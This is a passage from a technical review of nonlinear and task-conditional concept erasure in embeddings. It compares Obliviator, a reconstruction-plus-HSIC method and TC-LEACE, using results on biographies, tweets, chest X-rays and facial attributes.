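2. An eigenvalue problem finds kernel functions of ψ that have no covariance with Z but covary strongly with functions of φ, φᵢ and Y. The values of these functions become the input to the next stage, φᵢ₊₁.

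The first HSIC term removes the attribute, and the other three preserve useful information. Without task labels, the user drops the terms for Y. Akbari and colleagues keep the terms for φ and φᵢ even when labels are available, because HSIC adds up many relations and the optimiser may discard the weak ones. A feature only weakly related to Y may be more strongly related to φ.

Obliviator works in stages because the terms of its loss compete and the loss isn't convex. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder instead, accuracy fell for both the task and the attribute, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete. The second step of each stage makes task information easier for the next encoder to preserve. Obliviator also approximates its kernels with random features so that an update can use the whole training set, which reduces the error that comes from estimating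 HSIC on batches.

### What full erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on short biographies and two sets of tweets. For the biographies, the task was to predict one of 28 professions, and Z was gender. For the tweets, the task was to predict sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and Z was race, inferred from dialect. They plotted task accuracy against the accuracy of the best attempt to recover Z. By this measure, erasure is complete when the best attempt is no more accurate than always guessing the more common value, which is right 53.7% of the time for gender.

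Obliviator came close to this level on all three datasets, while the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short on BERT embeddings. With task labels, it removed race from the tweets with little loss of task accuracy. Removing gender from the biographies reduced accuracy more, by an amount that depended on the model. The curves for GPT-2 resembled those for BERT, and those for Llama-3.2-1B were better. For DeepSeek-7B with profession labels, Akbari and colleagues report only a mild loss at full erasure. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles the two properties, not necessarily a link between them in the world.

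Another test varied the association between race and sentiment, with the proportions of the two dialects reversed between happy and sad tweets. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and once recovery of race had fallen to 55%.

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
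| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss of accuracy to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of HSIC. But erasure over the whole dataset also enforces marginal independence. With the 80% split and equal numbers of each dialect, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits any sentiment predictor that is independent of race to 70% accuracy, even if HSIC is estimated perfectly.

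### Reconstruction plus independence

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) replace Obliviator's preservation terms with a decoder. An encoder turns the embedding φ into a code ψ, and the decoder reconstructs φ from ψ and the true value of Z. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times HSIC(ψ, Z). Because the decoder receives Z separately, the code needs to contain only the information in φ that Z doesn't provide.

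Their guarantee starts from I(φ; ψ), the mutual information between the embedding and the code. Since ψ is a function of φ, this equals I(Z; ψ) + I(φ; ψ | Z). If ψ is independent of Z, the first term is zero, so

I(φ; ψ) = H(φ | Z) − H(φ | ψ, Z)

where H is the uncertainty that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The data fix H(φ | Z), and perfect reconstruction makes H(φ | ψ, Z) zero. The code then retains as much information about φ as any code independent of Z can. Independence also means that no predictor can recover Z from it.

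The theory assumes that Z and an unobserved remainder U, independent of Z, generate the embedding, and that different pairs of Z and U give different embeddings. It also requires perfect reconstruction and independence in the population, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may achieve neither. The protection against predictors comes entirely from the independence, which the HSIC term only encourages. They also prove that when reconstruction is imperfect, the mean squared error in recovering U from the code and Z is at most L² times the reconstruction error, where L limits how much a small change in the embedding can alter the inferred U.

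If U depends on Z, no code can preserve all of U and remove all information about Z. Simai and colleagues simulated this with a three-coordinate U, gradually strengthening the association between one coordinate and Z. As the association grew, the code lost more of that coordinate but kept the other two almost perfectly. Recovery of Z from the code stayed at chance throughout.

On the biographies, their method preserved more profession accuracy than Obliviator when gender was about equally recoverable, and it did not use profession labels. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without those labels.

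| Embeddings | Gender recovery | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, reconstruction plus HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Profession accuracy on the original BERT embeddings was 80.5%. Near-complete erasure lowered it by about 6 points with this method and by 20 or more with Obliviator. Most of Obliviator's loss on BERT was therefore avoidable, and a method's trade-off curve gives only an upper limit on how much accuracy erasure has to remove. On DeepSeek, where the original accuracy was 84.8%, even the better version of Obliviator lost about 15 points in these runs, which is a substantial drop. The figures for both methods are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues reported whichever of five runs had the best trade-off.

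### Averages that match overall but differ within each label

Both methods, like LEACE, try to remove Z across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can leave Z recoverable among examples with the same task label, or even make it easier to recover.

Suppose Y and Z are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree 80% of the time, and the embedding is the pair (Y, Z). LEACE then leaves a single informative number, Y − 0.6Z.

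| Y | Z | Share of data | Y − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

The average is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 for Z = +1 and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for Z = −1. Because these averages match, the result linearly guards Z. But for either label, the number is 1.2 lower when Z = +1, so anyone who knows the label can recover Z exactly. The two largest groups are also only 0.8 apart, whereas their labels differ by 2, so any noise would make the labels easier to confuse.

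Erasure can also create this dependence. Suppose the embedding contained only Y, so it revealed nothing about Z beyond what the label does. Post-hoc orthogonalisation regresses the embedding on Z and subtracts the fitted part, using each example's own value of Z. The slope here is 0.6, so the result is again Y − 0.6Z, which reveals Z within each label.

The covariance between an embedding and Z is the average covariance within labels plus a part due to the association between Y and Z. In the example, these are −0.384 and +0.384 after erasure. If Y and Z are associated and the average embedding still differs between labels, the second part isn't zero, so the total can be zero only if some covariance remains within labels. Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict, because no embedding that is informative about such a label can satisfy both marginal and conditional independence.

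He, Li and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which enforces a linear version of conditional independence by removing the covariance with Z within each label. For binary Y and Z, it removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires Y and Z, but it can then be applied to new embeddings without them. In the example, it leaves only Y, so Z is still partly predictable from the result, but no more than from the label itself.

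They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, in a hypothetical scenario where a hospital shares embeddings for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
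|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on all images reached 0.804, so an auditor comparing the two figures would find no extra leakage. Within each diagnosis, however, the embeddings still predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. TC-LEACE leaked about as much within diagnoses and avoided three quarters of the loss in linear pneumothorax detection. Orthogonalisation increased this leakage. Across three networks, it raised a neural network's AUROC for the tube within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142, in one case from 0.803 to 0.946.

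TC-LEACE needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute. Only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to fit each 768-dimensional eraser. For new patients without pneumothorax, a linear attack reached 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. When He, Li and colleagues instead fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released, linear attacks did about as well as chance within both diagnoses after TC-LEACE, but reached 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

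They also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image networks. TC-LEACE preserved more linear task accuracy than LEACE when the two attributes were strongly associated, but its advantage across all pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attacks, and LEACE left at least 91% of the original within-label leakage. He, Li and colleagues don't offer a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target, but one could be built by replacing HSIC(ψ, Z) in the reconstruction method with an HSIC computed within each label.

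### What a failed recovery attempt shows

If a predictor can recover Z from held-out embeddings, that proves the embeddings contain information about Z, but a failure shows only that the predictors tried, with the training data they had, didn't find it. After LEACE, a linear predictor tested on the data used to fit the eraser will always fail, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new face images, linear predictors reached about 0.55, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

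Neural networks can also fail to detect an attribute that remains after erasure. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender with a single four-layer encoder, neural networks recovered it no better than chance, but a support vector machine (a kernel classifier) was about 80% accurate. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did equally well, so their earlier failure was due to training difficulties. For their main results, Akbari and colleagues used the highest accuracy from three neural networks and seven support vector machines.

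Simai and colleagues found smaller differences on the tweets about mentions, where always guessing the more common dialect was right 50.1% of the time. A neural network predicted the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the most similar training examples, with 57.3%.

The amount of data also matters. Simai and colleagues used HSIC to test whether their erased tweet embeddings were independent of race, on 20 separate samples of each size. If the embeddings were independent, a test at the 5% level would reject independence in about one of the 20 samples by chance.

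| Examples per sample | Rejections, mention task | Rejections, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Some dependence clearly remained, though the test doesn't show how accurately anyone could recover race from it. An auditor with only 1,000 examples would have missed the dependence.

An attacker may also know which map the developer applied. Simai and colleagues applied an affine map from earlier work to a language model's internal states, and new predictors then recovered the original toxicity label with 71.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84.9% after the researchers undid the map. The map was invertible, so it had removed no information and had only made the label harder to learn.
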